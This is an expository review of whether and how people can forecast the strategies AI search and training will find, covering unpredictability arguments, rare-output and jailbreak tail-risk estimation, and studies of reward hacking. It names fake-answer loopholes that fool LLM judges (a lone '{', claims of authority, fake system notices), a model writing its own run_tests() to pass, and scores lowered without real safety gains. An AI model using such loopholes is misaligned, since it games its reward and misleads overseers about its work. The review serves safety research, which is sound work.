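Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* is named after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who found that he could not write convincingly about a mind much more intelligent than his own. It uses the example of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. Anyone who could predict all of Deep Blue's moves could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. Its programmers were much weaker players, so they could not have predicted all its moves. But they knew that the program would try to win, and they could predict the result of a game better than the moves leading to it.

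A player can predict the result of a chess game without predicting the moves, even though the moves determine the result. Suppose a weaker player assigns a probability to each move Deep Blue might make in any position, and a second program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random using those probabilities. In any one position, the player's forecast is the same for both programs. Yet the player expects to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue, because Deep Blue chooses its moves for their effect on the game. If RandomBlue plays a move the player considered improbable, the move is probably bad, but if Deep Blue plays it, the move probably has a strength the player missed.

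The second concept, the *unforeseen maximum*, concerns goals. A designer gives an AI a goal because the best way they can think of to achieve it is beneficial. The AI considers more options and finds one that satisfies the goal better but does much less good, or does harm. Arbital's *Unforeseen maximum* gives an example from 2009, when the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed that an AI should maximise how much better it becomes at compressing the data from its senses. He expected this to motivate art and science. Yudkowsky suggested from the audience that the AI would instead build a device that encrypts long, regular strings of 1s and 0s and then reveals the key. The data would look random at first and then suddenly become very easy to compress, so the AI would score highly without learning anything worthwhile.

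The strategy was hypothetical, so nobody knows whether a real system would have chosen it. But the exchange shows that one person can foresee what another has missed, here within the same session. Arbital suggests that people overlook such strategies because they naturally search for normal, attractive ways to reach a goal. If so, designers would foresee more strategies by asking someone else to look for strange ones, as the AlphaEvolve team does with its critique agent.

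An AI is *cognitively uncontainable* if people cannot imagine or search all the options open to it. In the strong form, the AI's strategy depends on facts people don't know, so they would not recognise the strategy as a solution even if they saw it in advance. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* compares this to showing someone from the eleventh century a sketch of an air conditioner. They might understand cooling a house with river water, but they would lack the knowledge to see why the air conditioner should work.

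An AI can surprise people in this way without being more intelligent than they are. It may search a part of the space that people find difficult, as random mutation did when it produced Krcah's toppling towers. The difficulty also varies between tasks. In tic-tac-toe, for example, anyone who knows the basic strategy can draw against a perfect player, however intelligent that player is at other things.

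### Yampolskiy's proof

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, presents Vinge's idea as a formal proof. He wants to show that people cannot "precisely and consistently" predict the specific actions of a superintelligence, even if they know its final goals. The proof has four steps:

1. Suppose a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions.
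2. That person could then make the same decisions.
3. The person would therefore be as smart as the superintelligence.
4. A superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so the supposition must be false.

The proof rules out only a person who predicts every decision correctly. Suppose a chess player can guess 60% of an engine's moves, and the guesses are independent. The player would guess all 40 of the engine's moves in only about one game in 750 million, but would still be right about most individual moves. Yampolskiy accepts that better-than-random statistical prediction remains possible.

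The third step is weaker than it looks, because people can predict decisions without being able to work them out. Someone who sees a chess engine's chosen move on a screen before the engine plays it can predict the move perfectly, even if they could not have found it themselves. Designers can likewise run a copy of a system in a test environment or require it to submit a plan before it acts. These checks may reveal a strategy early enough to prevent harm, though they are not foresight in Popper's sense, because the search has already found the strategy. They help less if the strategy is strongly uncontainable, since the people who inspect the plan may not understand what it would do.

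Yampolskiy also cites Rice's theorem in support of his case. It shows that no single method can decide for every possible program whether it has a given non-trivial behaviour. But designers need to know about one program, and they can sometimes prove what they need about it. He also describes work by Israeli and Goldenfeld, who found that the large-scale behaviour of simple simulated systems can still be predictable even when nobody can work out their exact course without running them.

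Yampolskiy concludes from the proof that unpredictability will "forever make 100% safe AI an impossibility". This does not follow, because to guarantee that a system is safe, a designer has to know that none of its actions will be harmful, but does not have to know which actions it will take. A proof checker gives this kind of guarantee, because any proof it accepts is valid, whether or not anyone foresaw the proof. A similar guarantee may well be impossible for an AI that acts in the world, but showing this would need a different argument.

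### Four things to forecast

Much of the disagreement comes from using the word "predict" for different tasks. Before a search for a computer program begins, someone might try to forecast:

- the *exact strategy*, meaning the program itself
- its *kind*, for example that it will tamper with the scoring code
- its *rate*, for example that one draw in 1,000 will be a loophole program
- its *consequences*, such as whether it will pass the tests, do the job or damage something else.

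The table shows how far each argument counts against each forecast.

| Argument | Exact strategy | Kind | Rate | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popper | Impossible if new to the world | Impossible only if the kind is also new | Possible | Possible unless they depend on the new knowledge |
| Simonton's definition | Possible, but not with certainty that it will work | Possible | Possible | Possible |
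| Vinge and Yampolskiy | Impossible for at least some decisions | Possible | Possible | Possible, especially for the agent's own goal |
| Unforeseen maximum | Easy to miss | Easy to miss | Possible | A high score is predictable, but a good result is not |
| Strong uncontainability | Impossible | Often impossible | Possible only for surprises as a whole | Possible for the agent's own goal |

All of them allow a rate to be forecast. Cziko's bank-card thief has exactly a 1% chance of finding the code within 100 attempts, and can calculate this without knowing anything about the code. *Future of Science. How to Build and Assess Scenarios?* similarly observes that arguments against forecasting in research often assume the aim is to predict particular discoveries.

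Consequences are harder to forecast than the chess case suggests. In chess and Go, the selection criterion matches the purpose of the search. In the earlier program-writing example, Vinge's reasoning lets us predict that the search will return a program that passes the tests, but only about 15% of passing programs are sound. A surprising move from a strong chess engine is usually good, whereas a surprising program with a high score may well have exploited a flaw in the tests.

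The same problem affects a suggestion by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which Yampolskiy quotes. Bostrom thought that people might predict what a world with superintelligence would look like from the values of the superintelligence's creators. This works only if the creators give the system those values, and an unforeseen maximum is a case in which they have given it different ones.

Even a forecast that the stronger player will win can fail. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis et al., 2024) mentions research in which a search for weaknesses in Go programs modelled on AlphaZero found winning strategies simple enough for amateurs to learn. Anyone judging by such a program's record against strong players would have expected it to win.

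A forecast may also be right about who will win but leave out how, which can matter most. *real is rich* lists ways to win a real game of chess without playing well, such as bribing the opponent, moving pieces while the opponent is looking away or sabotaging the cameras. The evolved five-in-a-row player similarly won by crashing its opponents.

### Novelty depends on the observer

Whether a strategy is foreseeable also depends on the forecaster, as move 37 showed. Hughes and colleagues at Google DeepMind include this dependence in their definition of an *open-ended* system, which is one that keeps producing things that are both novel and learnable to a given observer. These things might be programs, scientific papers or successive versions of a Go player.

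Suppose an observer has seen the first t items and uses them to predict a later one, item T. Let L(t, T) be the average error of that prediction. The system is *novel* to this observer if, for any t and T, there is always some later item T′ that is harder to predict:

L(t, T′) > L(t, T).

It is *learnable* if seeing more items always makes a given future item easier to predict. For any t′ that is later than t but earlier than T,

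L(t′, T) < L(t, T).

In a simple invented case, the error equals the number of steps between the last item seen and the item predicted.

| Items seen | Error for item 4 | Error for item 5 | Error for item 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Errors grow from left to right, so the system is novel, and shrink from top to bottom, so it is learnable. An observer who watches for longer can better predict any given future item, but the error for the next item is always 1.

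Both conditions are necessary. Random static on a television is learnable at first, but once the observer knows that every pattern is equally likely, there is nothing more to learn and the static is no longer novel. If someone keeps switching the television to arbitrary new channels, it stays novel but isn't learnable, because past channels don't help the observer predict the next one.

According to Hughes and colleagues, successive versions of AlphaGo met both conditions for expert players. Studying earlier versions improved people's results, but each new version could still beat those who had studied them. An observer who already knew perfect play would have found nothing new, and an average player would eventually have been unable to learn from the program's style.

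Systems can also stop producing unexpected behavior. AdA, a DeepMind agent, learned to solve tasks in a simulated world with 25 billion possible task variants. After about a month of training, it began to gain fewer new abilities, partly because the tasks were not varied enough.

The definition lets the observer choose how to measure error, and this choice can decide whether a system counts as open-ended. An observer may soon have little left to learn about predicting the kind of the next exploit, yet be surprised forever by its exact text. The exploits in language-model searches fit this pattern so far, because most are new examples of kinds researchers had already seen in digital evolution.

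### When one unforeseen case is enough

Hughes and colleagues suggest that if some failures are impossible to predict, people and AI systems should become good at fixing them as they arise. This works for a crashed server or a false mathematical record, where the researchers can correct the selector and start again. Defenders of the stronger argument can reply that fixing failures afterward does not work if a single failure does great and irreversible harm. Knowing the kind or rate of such failures may not help much in that case.

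Suppose a system adopts a catastrophic strategy once in a million tasks, on average, and carries out five million tasks a year. The chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is over 99%, even if everyone knows the rate exactly. The forecast gives the designers a very good reason not to use the system, but it doesn't show them how to make the system safe.

A rate that low is also hard to establish. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million harmless trials, and the trials would have to resemble real use. Arbital uses the term *context disaster* for cases where the trials do not resemble real use because the system has fewer options during development than it will have later. Trials cannot reveal a harmful option that is not yet available to the system.

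Knowing the kind of strategy helps only if the designers can block every strategy of that kind. Arbital warns that when designers penalise one bad strategy, the next best is often a slight variation on it, as happened when Krcah changed his scoring rule. Removing something that every strategy of that kind needs is more effective. For example, a program that cannot write to the scoring files cannot tamper with them, even by a method nobody has thought of. Restrictions of this sort helped Thaman prevent most exploits, but the few that remained would be unacceptable if each were a catastrophe.

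Arbital favours going further and letting an AI choose only from options within boundaries that people have approved, rather than from everything except a list of forbidden options. Georgiev and colleagues' plan to restrict AlphaEvolve to simple step functions is a small example. Such limits reduce the need for foresight, but they can also exclude good strategies that nobody anticipated. Losing those strategies is hard to justify in mathematics, where a proof checker can test a surprising answer before anyone relies on it, but more reasonable for a system whose first mistake might be irreversible.

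## Attempts to forecast which strategies search will find

Designers often run a small search before a large one and check the results for problems. In the program-writing example, one draw in 1,000 is a loophole program. Someone who reads 1,000 draws will find no loophole program 37% of the time, because 0.999^1,000 is about 0.37.

If the true rate is p, the chance that 1,000 draws include no loophole programs is (1 − p)^1,000, which falls to 5% when p is about 3 in 1,000. A clean test therefore rules out rates above 3 in 1,000 with 95% confidence, but not lower rates. A search of 100,000 draws could still produce 300 loophole programs, and in the example it would produce about 100. More generally, n clean draws give an upper limit on the rate of about 3/n at the same confidence level.

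One acceptable answer to each question is even weaker evidence, because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five models that developers had trained to refuse them. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when sampled once per request, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when sampled 10,000 times per request.

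Another language model judged the answers, so some of that increase may reflect judging errors. If the judge wrongly marked one harmless answer in 10,000 as harmful, about 63% of requests would appear to fail even with a perfectly safe model. But the same judge found harmful answers to only 17.9% of the requests for Olmo-3-7B, so its false-positive rate was probably well below one in 10,000.

### Extrapolating from near misses

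A clean test contains more information if the tester measures how close each query came to causing a failure. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the chance that a given query produces the unwanted behaviour its *elicitation probability*. They can often calculate it without waiting for a failure, because a language model gives a probability to every piece of text it might write next. Their forecast has four steps:

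1. Convert each query's elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
2. Take the ten highest scores and note what share of the queries scored at least that high.
3. Fit a straight line relating the scores to the logarithms of these shares.
4. Extend the line to smaller shares, such as one query in 100,000.

If the line is straight, each tenfold increase in the number of queries divides the logarithm of the highest elicitation probability by the same factor. In the hypothetical example below, that factor is two.

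| Number of queries | Typical highest elicitation probability | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million | measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 | forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 | forecast |

A tester with 1,000 queries would probably see no failures, but could forecast that a set of 100,000 would include a query that fails one time in ten.

Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for help making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been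 very wrong.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed sentence, such as a particular wording of a recipe, and did not count other wordings that would be just as dangerous. In a smaller test, the researchers sampled real answers and searched them for a keyword. In 75% of cases, they correctly forecast whether any query would succeed more than half the time.

The method needs someone to name the behaviour in advance. It also assumes that later queries come from the same source as the test queries and that users don't adapt their requests to the model's responses. The researchers checked forecasts for deployments up to 1,000 times as large as the test.

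Even when test and deployment prompts come from the same source, a small test can miss a rare kind of prompt that matters. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) describes a game in which a model had to keep a password secret. Specially optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts, so a test of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. A line fitted to a test without these attacks describes only the ordinary prompts, so the forecast is too low.

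Forecasts can also be too low for real prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum used prompts marked as toxic and forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one of the worse cases it was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low, although the deployment set was only about eight times as large as the test set. Jones and colleagues generated all their queries about a substance from a single instruction, so those queries were probably more uniform than real prompts and easier to forecast.

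Schwarzer and Niekum change the model rather than the forecasting method. They repeatedly split the training prompts into a small test set and a large deployment set, and train the model to make the forecast more accurate. In the password game, this reduced the squared error by a factor of about 60 and made leaks much rarer. However, the model could learn to lower the measured score without becoming safer, for example by leaking the password later in its reply. To check for this, they sampled 8,064 longer replies before and after training. The original model leaked the password in 388 of them and the trained model in none.

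### Estimating rare outputs without waiting for them

Angell and colleagues use *importance sampling*. They sample from an altered model that misbehaves more often, then adjust the estimate to account for the alteration. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts, so 500 ordinary samples would probably include none. An altered version gives harmful answers half the time. Each harmful answer is 5,000 times as likely to come from the altered version, so it counts as 1/5,000 of an answer. If 500 samples from the altered version include 250 harmful ones, the estimate for the original model is (250 / 5,000) / 500, or one in 10,000.

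The researchers shift a model's internal activity in a direction associated with harmful answers. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but used 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method requires access to the model's internals and a judge that recognises the harmful answers.

The estimates also depended heavily on wording. The researchers had another model rephrase each request 25 times without trying to make it more effective. For one request, the probability that the model Phi-4 would answer harmfully rose from five in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. A precise estimate for one prompt may therefore be a poor guide to another prompt with the same meaning. Using 30% of the rephrased requests, the researchers accurately predicted the worst case among the other 70%. But they split the rephrased requests at random, so both parts would have included versions of the same original requests.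 This made the prediction easier than it would be for new requests.

Importance sampling fails if nobody can find an example of the behaviour. Wu and Hilton (2024), at the Alignment Research Center, studied this problem in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They fed random text to three very small models and estimated how often a chosen word or word fragment would be the model's top prediction. They ran about 4.3 billion inputs to establish the true rates, which were between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each estimation method could use only 65,536 runs.

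One method can estimate the probability of a rare output without the model ever producing it. It records the model's final internal state for each input and splits that state into two parts. It then combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 real states into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and counts how many would produce the chosen output. This works if the two parts vary independently, but in a real model they may not. Importance sampling was more accurate overall, and both methods did better than ordinary sampling.

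*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) reports that for the rarest outputs, importance sampling often found no examples and so gave an estimate of zero, while the recombination method tended to estimate too high. The paper's alternative works in stages, much like the iterated search for a three-step strategy. It keeps the internal states closest to producing the output, varies them, and repeats. The estimate is the product of the fractions kept at each stage, so nine stages that each keep one state in ten would give one in a billion.

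The staged method was more accurate than recombination on two of the three models and about equal on the third, if overestimates and underestimates count equally. If missing a danger is much worse than a false alarm, recombination can be better because it tends to overestimate. Both studies used models with at most four layers and one short output at a time. A loophole program can take countless forms, each with many lines of code, so these methods cannot yet come close to estimating how often a current model will write one.

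### Which loophole will training exploit first?

In reinforcement learning, training can make a loophole more common only if the loophole appears in the model's answers and earns a reward. Lyu and colleagues tested whether they could identify the first loophole a model would exploit by using exposure, a measure that combines both conditions. They used 14 known kinds of fake answer, including a lone "{" and a bare claim that the answer is correct, and seven language models as judges.

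Before fine-tuning, only 19 of the model's 174,760 responses contained one of these answers, so the researchers fine-tuned it on examples that included all 14 kinds, each making up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples. They then sampled the model 4,000 times on each set of problems to measure how often it produced each kind, and tried each fake answer on 471 problems to see how often the judges accepted it. They recorded the exposure of every kind before training began.

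The model exploited a loophole in 12 of the 36 main runs. The table shows how often each measure had ranked the first exploited loophole highest.

| Measure taken before training | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 of 12 |
| False-positive rate alone | 6 of 12 |
| Propensity alone | 2 of 12 |

In five runs, the first loophole to be exploited had neither the highest propensity nor the highest false-positive rate. This is probably because a loophole needs a certain number of rewards before it spreads, so the one that earns rewards fastest spreads first. Loopholes in these runs had earned between 234 and 804 rewards before the researchers counted them as exploited.

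The 12 runs started from only three versions of the model, so they are not 12 independent tests. Six further runs are more convincing because each had its own starting version. In each of these, the researchers seeded only two kinds of fake answer, chosen so that one had higher exposure and the other had a higher propensity or false-positive rate. The table shows two of these runs and gives exposure as the expected number of rewarded answers among the 256 in a training step.

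| Run | Fake answer | Propensity | False-positive rate | Exposure | First exploited? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Claim of authority | 2.13% | 61% | 3.33 | Yes |
| A | Unsupported explanation | 0.59% | 90% | 1.35 | No |
| B | Unsupported explanation | 1.40% | 90% | 3.23 | Yes |
| B | Fake system notice | 1.87% | 30% | 1.43 | No |

The exposure predictions were correct in all six runs. The researchers had also predicted when exploitation would begin. For run A, they predicted step 82, with a range of 44 to 153, and it began at step 60. In all six runs, exploitation began within the predicted range but earlier than the central prediction.

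Another test simulated fixing one loophole and predicting which one the model would exploit next. In four runs, the researchers used a fixed rule to block one kind of fake answer. Exposure correctly predicted the first loophole exploited in three of the runs, while the false-positive rate alone predicted it in none. In the fourth run, exposure wrongly predicted the fake system notice, which the judge accepted 30% of the time. The judge also accepted 26% of the model's ordinary answers, so the notice gained almost no advantage, because training compares each answer with others to the same problem.

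This comparison also explains why exploitation occurred only on hard problems. When most answers to a problem fail, an accepted fake is one of the few successes, so training reinforces it about 2.6 times as strongly as on an easy problem. On easy problems, fake answers with exposures as high as 9.4 did not spread.

Exposure measured at the start does not predict what happens after the first loophole takes over. In three of the six runs with two seeded kinds, the other kind later replaced the one that took over first. Once one fake answer fills most of the model's output, another can spread only if the judge accepts it more often. The judge's false-positive rate therefore matters more later in training.

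The study used one small model, and none of the unseeded runs produced an exploit. The study is good evidence that exposure can be used to rank known loopholes that a model already produces fairly often, but it does not test whether anyone can predict a loophole missing from the list.

A clean test is informative here because exploitation needs hundreds of rewarded answers rather than one. If a fake answer never appears in 4,000 samples, its propensity is below 7.5 in 10,000 with 95% confidence, which limits its exposure to 0.19. No loophole in the main runs took hold with an exposure below 1.92. In a much longer training run, however, a rarer loophole might be rewarded often enough to take hold.

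### When will a known loophole take over?

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) forecast the training step at which reward hacking becomes dominant, which they define as the first step where at least half of the model's answers hack the reward. They trained models on programming problems with deliberate loopholes. In one version, the instructions said that a function called run_tests() would check the program, but didn't show the function. A model could therefore receive full reward for a wrong program by writing its own run_tests() that accepted it.

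A model that hacked more often before training did not always reach the halfway point sooner. The order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of answers per problem all changed the timing. Generating more answers could make hacking happen earlier, because the model was more likely to find the loophole and be rewarded for it.

The researchers built a simulator, SimHack, that tracks the probabilities of a correct answer, a hack, and anything else on each problem. It learns from real training runs how a reward on one problem changes these probabilities on every problem. It can then simulate a different training plan without training the model.

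The researchers fitted the simulator to ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters, then used it to predict when hacking would begin in a model with 4 billion under eight training plans. The predicted median onset was off by 11.3% on average. Estimates from five real runs of the same plan were off by 23.5%, because the timing varied a lot from run to run. The researchers also used the simulator to help choose four ways of ordering the problems. In real training, hacking took over nearly twice as late with these orderings as with four standard ones.

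Deng and colleagues' findings are compatible with Lyu and colleagues' main result because the two studies make different comparisons. Lyu and colleagues use exposure to rank loopholes that compete within one run, where the problems, learning rate and starting model are the same for all of them. Deng and colleagues compare one loophole across different training plans. Their findings still count against using exposure alone to decide which plan is safer. A successful hack in their tasks earns full reward, so the initial hacking rate is close to exposure for a single draw, and that rate did not determine the onset of hacking. Lyu and colleagues' results on easy problems suggest the same limit.

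SimHack works only if the hack occurred in earlier runs and a detector recognised it, so it is most useful to developers who know about a loophole but cannot remove it.

### How many kinds remain unseen?

After collecting butterflies in Malaya for two years in the early 1940s, the British naturalist Alexander Corbet asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species he could expect to find on another trip. Eriksson (2026), in *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited*, notes that the same question arises with software bugs. The question also applies to kinds of loophole.

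The *Good–Turing estimate* gives the chance that the next draw will be of a new kind. Suppose a designer has sorted n loophole solutions into kinds. Any one of them would have been new if it had come last, provided no other solution was of the same kind. The solutions that meet this condition are those whose kind appears exactly once. If there are φ₁ such kinds, then

chance that the next one is new ≈ φ₁ / n.

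The probabilities give the same result. A kind with probability p appears exactly once in n draws with probability np(1 − p)^(n − 1). Dividing by n gives p(1 − p)^(n − 1), the chance that a given draw is of this kind and the other n − 1 are not. Summing over all kinds gives the chance that a given draw is of a kind not found among the other n − 1. This is almost the same as the chance that the next draw, after all n, is of a kind not yet seen.

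*Rarity of Singletons Matters* (Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar, 2026) gives an example in which a language model answered the same question about oil producers 15 times. The model gave six different answers, which appeared 8, 2, 2, 1, 1 and 1 times. Three answers appeared once, so the estimate is 3/15, or 0.20, and the researchers put the true value at 0.21. The close match is partly luck, since one more or one fewer answer that appeared once would change the estimate by about 0.07.

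The estimate also depends on how the designer sorts candidates into kinds. If any difference in the text makes a new kind, nearly every long program is unique, so the estimate would be close to 1. If all programs that tamper with the tests count as one kind, it could be close to 0. The estimate can also be zero when some kinds remain unseen. In the program-writing example, if all 1,000 draws are failures and the designer counts failures as one kind, the formula gives zero even though loophole and sound programs exist.

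A related formula, the *Good–Toulmin estimate*, forecasts how many new kinds will appear if the search continues. Let φ₂ be the number of kinds seen twice, φ₃ the number seen three times, and so on. With t times as many further draws as there have been so far,

expected new kinds ≈ tφ₁ − t²φ₂ + t³φ₃ − …

In the oil example, φ₁ = 3, φ₂ = 2 and φ₈ = 1. The table compares the formula's result with the expected result if the remaining 21% of probability is divided equally among 21 other answers, as Vipulanandan and colleagues assume.

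| Further answers | Good–Toulmin forecast of new ones | Expected new ones |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.78 | 1.0 |
| 15 | 0 | 2.9 |
| 30 | −258 | 5.5 |

The last forecast is absurd because the answer seen eight times contributes −2⁸, or −256. The formula is useful for forecasting up to about as many new draws as the original sample contained, and even that requires a larger sample than this one. Eriksson explains that modified versions reduce the influence of these terms and can forecast further ahead, but only up to a multiple of the sample size that grows with the logarithm of that size. If the multiple were the natural logarithm, 1,000 draws would support a forecast of about 7,000 more, and a million draws about 14 million more.

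Forecasting further requires assuming how common the rare kinds are. If they follow a power law, the number of new kinds can be estimated as S × ((1 + t)^α − 1), where S is the number of kinds seen so far, t is the number of further draws divided by the number already made, and α is φ₁/S, the fraction of kinds seen exactly once. Suppose a search has found 100 kinds, 30 of them once. With 99 times as many further draws, the formula predicts about 300 more kinds. The original sample cannot guarantee that the power law continues that far.

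*Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2025) uses a modified estimate to work out how many mathematical theorems language models can name. The researchers asked each model 30,000 times for 20 theorems. ChatGPT-4o named 702 different ones, and the researchers estimated that it would reach 1,189 with 100 times as many answers. ChatGPT-3.5 named 868, but its estimated total was lower, at 1,064. The natural logarithm of the sample size is only about 13, so extrapolating by a factor of 100 is ambitious, and these totals are better read as rough guesses.

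All these estimates assume that the generator stays the same. They could mislead in a retraining loop like the one Avestimehr and colleagues analysed, where the probabilities change between rounds and the verifier's mistakes can look like new discoveries.

### What the forecasts leave out

None of these methods forecasts an exact strategy. The table compares what they offer for forecasting the kind of strategy, its rate and its consequences.

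| Method | Kind | Rate | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean test | No | Upper limit only | No |
| Tail extrapolation | Must be named in advance | Yes, for larger deployments | Only whether the named harm will occur |
| Rare-output estimation | Must be named in advance | Yes, for chosen inputs | No |
| Exposure | Which listed loophole comes first | At the start of training, with a rough onset | No |
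| SimHack | Must be known and detectable | Yes, throughout training | Partly, through the share of correct answers |
| Good–Turing and related estimates | How many are unseen, but not which | Chance that the next draw is new | No |

A developer could combine the methods, using exposure to decide which known loopholes to fix first and Good–Turing to estimate how often the search will produce something missing from the list of known loopholes. A low Good–Turing estimate would make the exposure ranking more trustworthy, at least until training changes the model.

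Estimating how many kinds of strategy remain unseen does not show how much any of them matters. Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, where they searched for useful pieces of a prompt. They estimated how many pieces remained undiscovered and extended a curve to predict how much these would improve the prompt. The predictions worked well up to eight pieces ahead. But an undiscovered piece could still have an unexpectedly large effect, and they tried to model the largest effects directly without success. They also note that their estimates cover only pieces the same sampling process could still find, so a different generator might find others.
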